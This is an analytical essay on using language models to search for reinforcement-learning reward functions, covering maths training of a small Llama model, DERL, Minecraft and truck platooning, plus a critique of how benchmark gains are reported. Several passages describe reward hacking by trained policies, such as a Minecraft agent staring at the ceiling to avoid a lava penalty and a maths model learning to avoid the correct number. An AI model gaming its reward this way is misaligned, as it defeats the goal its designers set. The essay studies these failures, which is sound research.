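Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, searched for reward functions for training a language model to solve school maths problems. The policy is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model from Meta. Its state is the question plus the text it has written so far, and each action adds a token. The reward program scores the finished answer once, whereas a robot's reward function gives a score at every step.

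The problems come from GSM8K, which has 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. The model has to put its reasoning in one marked section and the final number in another. The task score comes from an answer key, so the search doesn't need demonstrations, unlike GRACE, which Sapora and colleagues also tested on phone-control tasks.

Every reward includes three hand-written functions. Two of them together give up to 5 points for correct formatting. The third gives 3 points for the right number, partial credit for a near miss, −1.5 for a wrong number and −2.5 for no number. A candidate function adds its score to theirs but can't replace them.

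The best candidate in the search, `thinking_steps_count`, counts the lines of reasoning. It gives 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the reasoning section is missing. It never checks the answer, but the full reward still gives a correct answer 4.5 points more than a clearly wrong one with the same format, so extra lines can't make up for a wrong number.

The learning algorithm also limits the damage. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to the same question, four in this case, and gives each an advantage of

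*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where *r* is the answer's total reward. The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive advantage. If all four answers have at least three lines, the line bonus adds 3 to each of them and cancels out. After training, at least 90% of the model's answers to the test questions had three lines or more, so by then the bonus probably had little effect.

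Ahmadi and colleagues checked whether the model was padding its reasoning with empty lines, and found that correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and more arithmetic per line. But the printed code ignores empty lines, so padding would have raised the reward only if the added lines contained text. The arithmetic count is some evidence that the model wasn't adding such filler.

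Other candidate rewards looked just as sensible but made the model much less accurate. One subtracted a point if the correct answer appeared in the reasoning, to stop the model from copying it. Good reasoning usually arrives at the answer, so the model learned to avoid the right number and solved only 5.5% of the problems. Another gave 3 points for reasoning between 100 and 400 characters long and −1 otherwise, which cut off longer derivations, and accuracy fell to 9.4%.

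The worst reward function gave its largest bonus to correct answers with at most 30 words of reasoning, and the model got 3% right. Ahmadi and colleagues blame all three failures on harsh terms that don't depend on correctness, but they describe this function as rewarding only correct answers.

### Fifty runs and a league table

Kimi K2, a language model from Moonshot AI, wrote ten reward programs in each of five rounds. After automatic checks, each program served as the reward for 500 steps of training the Llama model. Training updated only about 83 million added parameters, not the model's original 3 billion, which is a common way to save memory. Each run took 40 to 50 minutes, and the whole search took about 40 hours on a single consumer graphics card. Eureka's searches used up to 192 GPU-hours, so a search that trains a language model doesn't have to be slower, at least with a small model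 and short runs.

The feedback is much less detailed than Eureka's. The next prompt lists each earlier reward's name, round, F1 score and accuracy, and includes an instruction to write rewards that cover something new. It contains no training curves or sample answers. It also omits the best reward's code, so Kimi K2 sees the earlier scores but writes new rewards instead of revising the best one.

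Half of each entry in that table is redundant. The ranking uses F1, which normally balances two kinds of error, and Ahmadi and colleagues say it balances correctness against format. But they count every question as a correct answer, a wrong one or a missing one, and with those definitions

F1 = 2*a* / (1 + *a*),

where *a* is the accuracy. An accuracy of 0.660 always gives an F1 of 0.795, whatever the mix of wrong and missing answers.

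The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. The three hand-written functions alone reached 0.609, so the average first-round candidate lowered the score slightly. A single reward that scores 0.059 instead of 0.609 lowers its round's average by 0.055, which is more than the whole improvement over five rounds. The median also rose, with a dip in the third round, and the three best rewards all came from the last two rounds. If the rounds were equally good, that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The league table may have helped a little, but nobody compared these results with those of fifty drafts written without it.

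Ahmadi and colleagues used a different control, training the model on five rewards drawn at random from the fifty. This gave an F1 of 0.047, and they concluded that the ranked feedback causes the gain. But the draw included the worst reward of the search. About 72% of such draws would have avoided all three disastrous rewards, so this single draw is weak evidence about a typical set of five. And since all fifty rewards came from the same feedback loop, the control tests the selection of rewards after the search, not the feedback during it.

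### How large was the gain?

The best result came from adding up five of the discovered rewards, one from each round, on top of the hand-written functions:

| Reward | Accuracy on the 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| Three hand-written functions | 43.8% |
| With the best single candidate | 64.9% |
| With five candidates, one per round | 66.0% |
| The same five, retrained with two new seeds | 65.2% and 62.7% |

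Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that a combination beats any single reward. Its average over three seeds is 64.6%, though, no better than the best single reward. (That reward's score is the highest of fifty single runs, so it is probably a little lucky.)

None of these figures comes from held-out problems. The Llama model didn't train on the test questions, but the search used all 1,319 of them to rank every candidate, write the feedback, and report the result. The overlap can't explain most of the gain. Scores across the three seeds have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, so the best of fifty equally good rewards would appear almost 4 points better than it is, but the gain was 22 points. The test questions influenced the search only through fifty scores, so a reward is unlikely to fit them by accident. The search could easily have ranked candidates on a thousand training questions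 set aside for that purpose.

A bigger doubt is that part of the 22-point gain may come from better formatting instead of better maths, because an answer counts only if the number is in the right marked section. When Ahmadi and colleagues accepted a number anywhere in the text, the score for a combination of three discovered rewards rose from 58.5% to 67.7%, level with the larger combinations. They don't give this more lenient score for the hand-written functions alone, so we can't tell how large the gain would be without the formatting rule. Their comparison with other small models also leaves out the untrained Llama model, which would show what the training added.

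### Training the model that writes the rewards

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, handle both the feedback and the test data differently. In their system, DERL, the model that proposes rewards learns from the results. It has only 0.5 billion parameters, and it doesn't write free code. People supply a few ready-made checks, which the paper calls primitives, and the model writes a formula that combines them. For maths, there are four:

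- *g*₁: the answer is correct.
- *g*₂: the answer is in the required box.
- *g*₃: the text contains markers such as "Step 1".
- *g*₄: the correct number appears anywhere in the text.

The proposer writes eight formulas per step, and a separate policy trains on each. The policies' scores are then the reward for training the proposer, again with GRPO. The proposer becomes more likely to write the formula whose policy scored highest, and others like it. DERL uses past results to update the proposer's weights and never changes its prompt, whereas Eureka puts those results in the prompt.

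Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback here. If all eight formulas are equally good, their scores still differ by chance, and the division turns those small differences into an update of the usual size.

Cheng and colleagues split the original training questions 80 to 20. During the search, they train policies on the larger part and score them on the smaller. They then train a new policy on all the training questions with the chosen reward before using the test set for the first time. Their reported results therefore come from questions that played no part in choosing the reward, unlike those of Ahmadi and colleagues.

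They also ran a comparison on GSM8K that bears on the value of rewriting, using a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and the same four checks. A second version replaced the proposer with GPT-4o, which received the previous formulas and their scores and wrote new ones, as in Eureka but without training statistics. A third version drew formulas at random from the untrained proposer.

| Proposer | Average accuracy of its proposals | Final policy |
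|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | – | 75.8% |
| Random formulas | Fell from 76.1% to 74.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o with earlier scores | Stayed between 76.2% and 77.0% | 77.2% |
| DERL | Rose from 75.1% to 78.3% | 79.2% |

GPT-4o's proposals started higher than DERL's but didn't improve from step to step. The feedback may explain this better than any weakness in GPT-4o, because a list of scores gives the model little to reason from. The final gap of two points is not much larger than the uncertainty from testing on 1,319 questions, though DERL's rising curve makes luck a less likely explanation.

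The gains in maths are modest because a check of the final answer is already a good reward. On MATH, a harder set of problems, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with that check alone scored 59.1%. Training with the plain average of all four checks gave 54.9%, and DERL's formulas gave between 60.5% and 60.9%. The gains were larger in ALFWorld, a household game played in text, where success comes only after many actions. On two types of task that the search had never used, policies succeeded 29.7% of the time with the success signal alone, 56.3% with the best earlier method and 65.0% with a DERL formula.

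DERL can use only ready-made checks, which makes the search easier and rules out many of the failures that unrestricted code can produce. It also means that DERL could not have found `thinking_steps_count` unless somebody had supplied a line counter. DERL can still correct for a faulty check. When Cheng and colleagues reversed the sign of the formatting check, the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

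### Minecraft in 2023

The loop left robotics almost as soon as it existed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Auto MC-Reward*, applied a version of it to Minecraft, a video game in which a player explores a world of blocks. Finding a diamond can take tens of thousands of steps, and lava kills careless explorers. GPT-4 fills three roles:

- The *designer* writes the reward program. It may store information between steps, such as the last distance to a tree.
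- The *critic* checks the code against the task and against the designer's stated intentions, and can send it back up to three times.
- The *trajectory analyser* reads the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts and suggests what the next version should take into account.

The system revises a single program and returns the last version instead of the highest-scoring one, so a lucky score can't determine which version it returns.

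The designer can't choose the size of the rewards. It writes one function for success or disaster and one for progress, and only their signs count:

*R* = sign(success or disaster) + 0.1 × sign(progress).

This removes the numbers that language models often get wrong, but small rewards at each step can still add up to more than the reward for finishing. At the discount factor of 0.99 used here, receiving 0.1 per step forever is worth 10, while finishing is worth 1.

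In the search for diamonds, the analyser's suggestions led to several revisions of the reward function. The first version rewarded movement, and the agent walked back and forth. The second rewarded reaching new locations, but the agent kept dying in lava. When the third added a penalty for having lava in view, the agent stared at the ceiling or the floor, where it saw none. The next version restricted how far it could look up or down, and the agent turned left or right to go around the lava.

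Training was too slow to start from a random policy. Li, Yang and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate about 153 hours of recorded play by a scripted agent, and then improved it with PPO for 256,000 steps, a tiny amount by the standards of Isaac Gym. The results, as success rates:

| Task | Imitation only | Plain success signal | MineCLIP reward | Auto MC-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find diamond ore underground | 38.9% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 45.2% |
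| Reach a tree on the plains | 2.5% | 4.3% | 65.6% | 73.4% |
| Reach a cow on the plains | 22.4% | 12.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% |

(MineCLIP is a neural network that scores how well the picture on the screen matches a description of the task.)

On the diamond task, the designer's program alone reached 35.1%, worse than the policy it started from. With the critic it reached 40.5%, with the analyser 43.1%, and with both 45.2%. Feedback from failed attempts improved on the first drafts.

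### A hundred trucks

Trucks that drive close behind one another save fuel, but they have to meet first. *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 trucks on a network of 41 cities around Shanghai. Each truck decides when to wait at a city, how fast to drive, or both, and has only partial information about the others. Waiting helps only if other trucks arrive. Because those trucks are also still learning, training scores fluctuate more than with a single robot.

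That makes it risky to rank runs by their highest score, as Eureka does. Wei and colleagues first discard every run whose score didn't rise overall, or whose late scores vary more than half as much as its early ones. From the remaining runs, they still choose the one with the highest peak score.

GPT-4o writes four reward functions, then four rewrites in each of four further rounds. It is told to add a component in one rewrite, simplify in another, change the weights in a third, and try a different idea in the fourth. The best reward function stays in the pool and is used for training again alongside its rewrites. In one published search, changing the weights in two rounds produced reward functions that did worse than their parent. Unlike Eureka's search, this one then returned to the parent and improved it by adding a component.

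The different idea produced the best rewrite in four of the six searches in the first round, in one in the second, and in none after that. New drafts seem to help most while the current program is still poor.

The simulator's code doesn't show what makes a group of trucks a platoon, so Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4o background knowledge and had it answer questions about the code before writing reward functions. This cut the number of programs that crashed from 55 in 600 to 4.

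The score is either the fuel saving or, when delays count, the share of distance driven in platoons minus the average delay as a share of travel time:

| What trucks control | Score | Human-written reward | Eureka | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Fuel | 15,324 | 14,451 | 17,314 |
| Speed | Fuel | 11,018 | 10,594 | 10,656 |
| Both | Fuel | 11,115 | 10,009 | 11,904 |
| Waiting | Platoons minus delay | 0.610 | 0.715 | 0.716 |
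| Speed | Platoons minus delay | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.435 |
| Both | Platoons minus delay | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.483 |

The human-written rewards did worst when delays counted, because they had to balance two goals. Even Eureka with only four candidates per round beat them there. Wei and colleagues report an average gain of 10% over the human rewards, but they mostly divided the gain by their own score. Dividing by the human score, as is usual, gives about 12%. The final comparison uses the same freight tasks as the search, so it doesn't show whether the rewards would work for other deliveries.

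### Which parts carried over?

Writing rewards as code, training on them and using the results to propose better ones worked in every case, although DERL used formulas instead of free-form code. Each case also had a measure of success that was easy to check, such as an answer key, a diamond or a fuel bill. *READY* (2026) searches for rewards to train a policy that tunes a numerical optimiser while the optimiser runs, and reports that these rewards also work on tasks the search never used.

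Searches for rewards to train language models mostly dropped Eureka's reward reflection. When a reward scores a whole answer once, there is no course of an episode to summarise, and these searches passed on little more than scores. They could have passed on more. Neither maths search tried putting a few wrong answers in the prompt, which would be the closest equivalent of the failed attempts that helped so much in Minecraft.

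The searches also had to start from a policy that was already trained. The language models could already do some maths, and the Minecraft agent could already play, so a short training run was enough to compare rewards. However, such a search finds a reward for improving one particular policy, so a model that already reasons in several lines would gain little from `thinking_steps_count`.

Test data also needs more care than in a simulator. A simulator can generate new starting positions for the final evaluation, but a question set is finite, so a search that ranks fifty rewards on the test questions has no unused ones left for the final result. DERL solves this without extra training runs by splitting the training questions.

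## How far can the published gains be compared?

*RF-Agent* reports an average normalised score for Eureka of 0.63 or 2.00 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, depending on the language model, while the rerun by Liu and colleagues gives 2.14. Most of the difference between 0.63 and 2.00 comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet drawer. Averages like these are hard to compare without knowing how each was computed.

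### A small denominator

The human-normalised score, which puts speeds, distances and success rates on one scale, is

(method − sparse) / |human − sparse|,

where "sparse" is the score from training directly on *F*. It works well when the human reward is much better than the sparse one. On Ant, the baselines in *RF-Agent* are 0.14 and 6.75, so the denominator is 6.61.

On the drawer task, the two success rates used to normalise the score are 0.04 and 0.11, so the denominator is 0.07. Opening the drawer in one more attempt out of ten therefore adds 0.1/0.07, or about 1.4, to the normalised score. To gain as much on Ant, a method would have to raise the robot's speed by 9.4, which is more than the robot's total speed with the human reward.

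The denominator is also very uncertain. The two drawer baselines have standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.07 between training runs. With five runs each, the baselines' difference of 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.05. A policy that always opens the drawer would score about 8 if the true difference were one standard error larger, and over 40 if it were one standard error smaller.

*F* can't exceed 1 on the drawer task, so the drawer program's score of 11.98 in *Eureka* means that the human and sparse scores in that experiment were at most 0.083 apart. With the baselines from *RF-Agent*, 11.98 would mean a drawer open about 88% of the time. That is a very good result, but the score is so large mostly because the human reward worked badly.

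With the absolute value, better methods still score higher when the human reward does worse than the sparse one. But in that case the human reward scores −1, so a score of 1 no longer means human-level performance.

### Limiting each task

Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to the range from 0 to 3 before computing Eureka's 52% average improvement. Without the limit, a drawer score of 11.98 would raise the average over 29 tasks by 31 percentage points. Neither *RF-Agent* nor the MLREF paper mentions a limit, and the published averages can be reproduced from the task scores only if no limit is applied (apart from a discrepancy for Revolve, discussed below).

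Here are four ways to summarise the same seven results from Liu and colleagues, using the baselines they took from *RF-Agent*:

| Summary of the normalised scores | Eureka | RF-Agent | MLREF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, as published | 2.14 | 2.62 | 3.29 |
| Average, each task limited to 0–3 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 1.76 |
| Average without the drawer task | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.56 |
| Median task | 1.85 | 1.85 | 1.52 |

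MLREF's 25.2% lead disappears in all three alternatives, where Eureka comes first or ties for first. The drawer alone accounts for 13.7 of MLREF's total of 23.0.

However, the limit hides real differences. The three methods opened the drawer 40%, 70% and nearly 100% of the time, but with the limit each gets a score of 3. MLREF was clearly better at this task, but that result gives someone who wants a reward for a running robot little reason to prefer it.

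Another problem is that Liu and colleagues trained their final policies for 20,000 epochs, while *RF-Agent* used the benchmarks' default training lengths for its human and sparse baseline scores. Judging by the logs in *Eureka*, those defaults are about 3,000 epochs for the Shadow Hand and 1,000 for the humanoid. The human rewards might have scored higher with 20,000 epochs, so the normalised scores probably overstate the gain over human designers. The difference doesn't affect the raw scores of the three search methods, which all had the same final training.

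### Which result does a paper report?

Ma and colleagues report the best of five restarts in their main results, where each restart is a complete search. If search outcomes follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations better than a typical search. A user who runs only one search should expect a smaller gain than the published one.

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, MLREF's result is the best of three short searches, while Eureka's comes from a single long one. The best of three searches is on average 0.85 standard deviations above a typical search. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of reusing components from the effect of running several short searches instead of one long one. Giving Eureka two searches of 40 runs would have helped to separate these effects.

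Ma and colleagues take the highest task score from ten checkpoints in each final training run, then average these maxima over five runs. *RF-Agent* also uses each run's maximum. Taking the maximum favours unstable policies. Suppose one policy scores 0.6 at every checkpoint, and another alternates between 0.4 and 0.8. Both average 0.6, but the second is scored as 0.8. A user could save that checkpoint, but would need an *F* to identify it.

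The same rule applies to all rewards, but it may help Eureka's more than the human-written ones. On the two-handed tasks, training curves for Eureka's rewards were less smooth on average. Ma and colleagues suspect that the PPO settings, which suit the human-written rewards, are the cause.

Those PPO settings favour the human baseline. The search partly compensates by trying 80 rewards with the same settings and keeping one that works. A fairer comparison would tune PPO separately for the human and generated rewards, with the same number of trials for each.

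Using the same *F* to select a reward and to report its score favours the search. Eureka's rewrite for CatchUnderarm, which put less weight on rotation, may score higher on *F* but work less well for someone who wants the object to arrive the right way up.

Ma and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the two-handed tasks from 100 training runs, five for each of 20 final rewards, and call the improvement statistically significant. The runs show how consistent the results are when training with those particular rewards, but not how much the results would change if the whole search were repeated and found different rewards.

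### How much does the language model explain?

When Ma and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 in Eureka, scores fell, but they describe the results as comparable with GPT-4's on most tasks. Reporting the best of five restarts may have hidden part of the difference, because it can make an unreliable search look almost as good as a reliable one.

*RF-Agent* provides a more useful comparison, because it tests three methods with two models. Since the drawer distorts these averages too, the last two columns leave it out:

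| Method | GPT-4o-mini, published | GPT-4o, published | GPT-4o-mini, no drawer | GPT-4o, no drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| Revolve | 0.67 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.70 | 2.68 | 1.25 | 1.34 |

(Revolve's published 0.67 doesn't follow from its seven task scores, which average about 1.06.)

RF-Agent still leads when the drawer task is excluded, so its advantage doesn't depend on that task. But with GPT-4o, its lead over Eureka shrinks from 34% to 12%. The choice of model matters about as much as the choice of method. Switching Eureka from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o raises its average by 0.36, while switching from Eureka to RF-Agent with GPT-4o-mini raises it by 0.42. With GPT-4o, switching methods adds only 0.15.

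An elaborate search may mainly make up for a weak model, or some tasks may leave little room for improvement. On Anymal, where a four-legged robot follows velocity commands, a perfect score is 0. RF-Agent reached −0.01 with GPT-4o-mini, and all three methods reached that score with GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues found a larger effect in MLREF when they replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4o. On average, the system kept 40.9% of its performance over three tasks, a greater loss than from removing any one part of the method. The loss varied enormously between tasks:

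| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: speed | 12.47 | 10.77 | 86% |
| Block Stack: success rate | 0.313 | 0.101 | 32% |
| Bottle Cap: success rate | 0.987 | 0.041 | 4% |

The claim that the language model matters more than any part of MLREF depends on one task, Bottle Cap. On the other two tasks, the GPT-4o version kept 59%, about the same as the version without a module pool (60%). The versions without weight optimisation and without reflection did worse, at 54% and 48%.

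GPT-4o's failure there is also surprising, because in *RF-Agent* a search with the smaller GPT-4o-mini matched or slightly exceeded the human reward on Bottle Cap. That search could test up to 512 reward programs, compared with MLREF's 81, so the smaller model may have needed the extra attempts. GPT-4o may also have performed poorly with MLREF's format, in which the model plans changes to a pool before writing code. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by contrast, ran in a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the newer model has more knowledge of rewards or is just better at planning.

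These results show that it is unsafe to compare a new method's scores with those in an older paper. *RF-Agent* reports that Eureka reached a speed of 5.77 on Ant with GPT-4o, while in the rerun by Liu and colleagues it reached 12.35 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The search procedure was the same, but the model and the training length differed. A new method that reached 9 would far exceed the first figure but fall well short of the second.

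### Could the models have seen the benchmark code?

Eureka's script keeps the human reward out of the prompt, but that doesn't help if the reward was in the model's training data. Ma and colleagues considered this unlikely for GPT-4, because both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, GPT-4's knowledge cutoff. They acknowledge that researchers had already widely used many of the Isaac Gym tasks in other simulators before then.

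Newer language models are more likely than earlier ones to have seen rewards for these benchmarks during training. The code for both benchmarks is public, as is the code for Eureka and Revolve. The *Eureka* paper also prints several successful rewards, including the drawer program and two for the Shadow Hand. A model trained in 2025 or 2026 could have seen the human reward, Eureka's improvement on it, and a discussion of why the improvement worked.

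The low correlation between Eureka's rewards and the human ones is some evidence against copying, but it is weak. Suppose one reward is −*d* and another is exp(−20*d*), where *d* is a distance spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both rewards always increase as the distance shrinks, but their correlation is only about 0.52. A model could therefore copy the idea of a human reward, apply an exponential as Eureka's prompt suggests, and produce a reward that looks quite different by this measure. The correlations were also higher on simpler and more familiar tasks. The model may have partly recalled known rewards, but a simpler explanation is that easy tasks have obvious rewards.

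The two new Ant tasks in *RF-Agent* are a more direct test. With GPT-4o-mini, all three search methods did far better than the sparse reward:

| New task | Sparse reward | Eureka | Revolve | RF-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on its back | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Run to a checkpoint and return | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

This is good evidence that the searches can do more than reproduce a stored reward for the exact task, although the robot and its state variables were familiar. Because the new tasks have no human-written reward for comparison, the results can't show whether exposure inflates the gains over human rewards on the old tasks.

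GPT-4o's failure on Bottle Cap is also evidence against simple recall. The benchmark was public two years before GPT-4o appeared, and the human-written reward for this task has a high success rate, so a model that could reproduce it should have scored much higher than 0.041. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is newer, though, and its training data may include more material about the benchmark.

Exposure to published rewards during training should distort comparisons with human-written rewards, or between an old model and a new one, more than comparisons between methods that use the same model. Those methods all benefit from whatever the model remembers, though perhaps not equally. Researchers could test for exposure by changing a benchmark task so that its published reward no longer works, while keeping the task about as difficult. If the model's first drafts were much worse on the changed version, recall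 would be a likely reason.

### What should a fair comparison report?

At a minimum, a paper that compares reward searches should include:

- The raw score for every task, together with human and sparse baselines trained for the same length of time. If it reports a normalised average, it should state any limits and give the median too.
- The number of complete searches and the result of each one, plus the total number of training runs. The best search can appear as an extra figure.
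- Scores for the final policy as well as the best checkpoint, from training seeds that played no part in the search.
- Results for every method with the same version of the same language model, and preferably with a second model.
- At least one measure of behaviour that the search didn't use for selection or feedback.
- Some new or altered tasks, with human rewards written for them by people who have the same *F* and a stated amount of time and training.

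Most of these items need little or no extra computation, because the researchers already have the raw scores, the checkpoints and the results of each restart. Repeating the search and testing a second language model need much more. Researchers who don't have enough computation to do this on 17 tasks could do it on five, as long as they choose the five before seeing the results.
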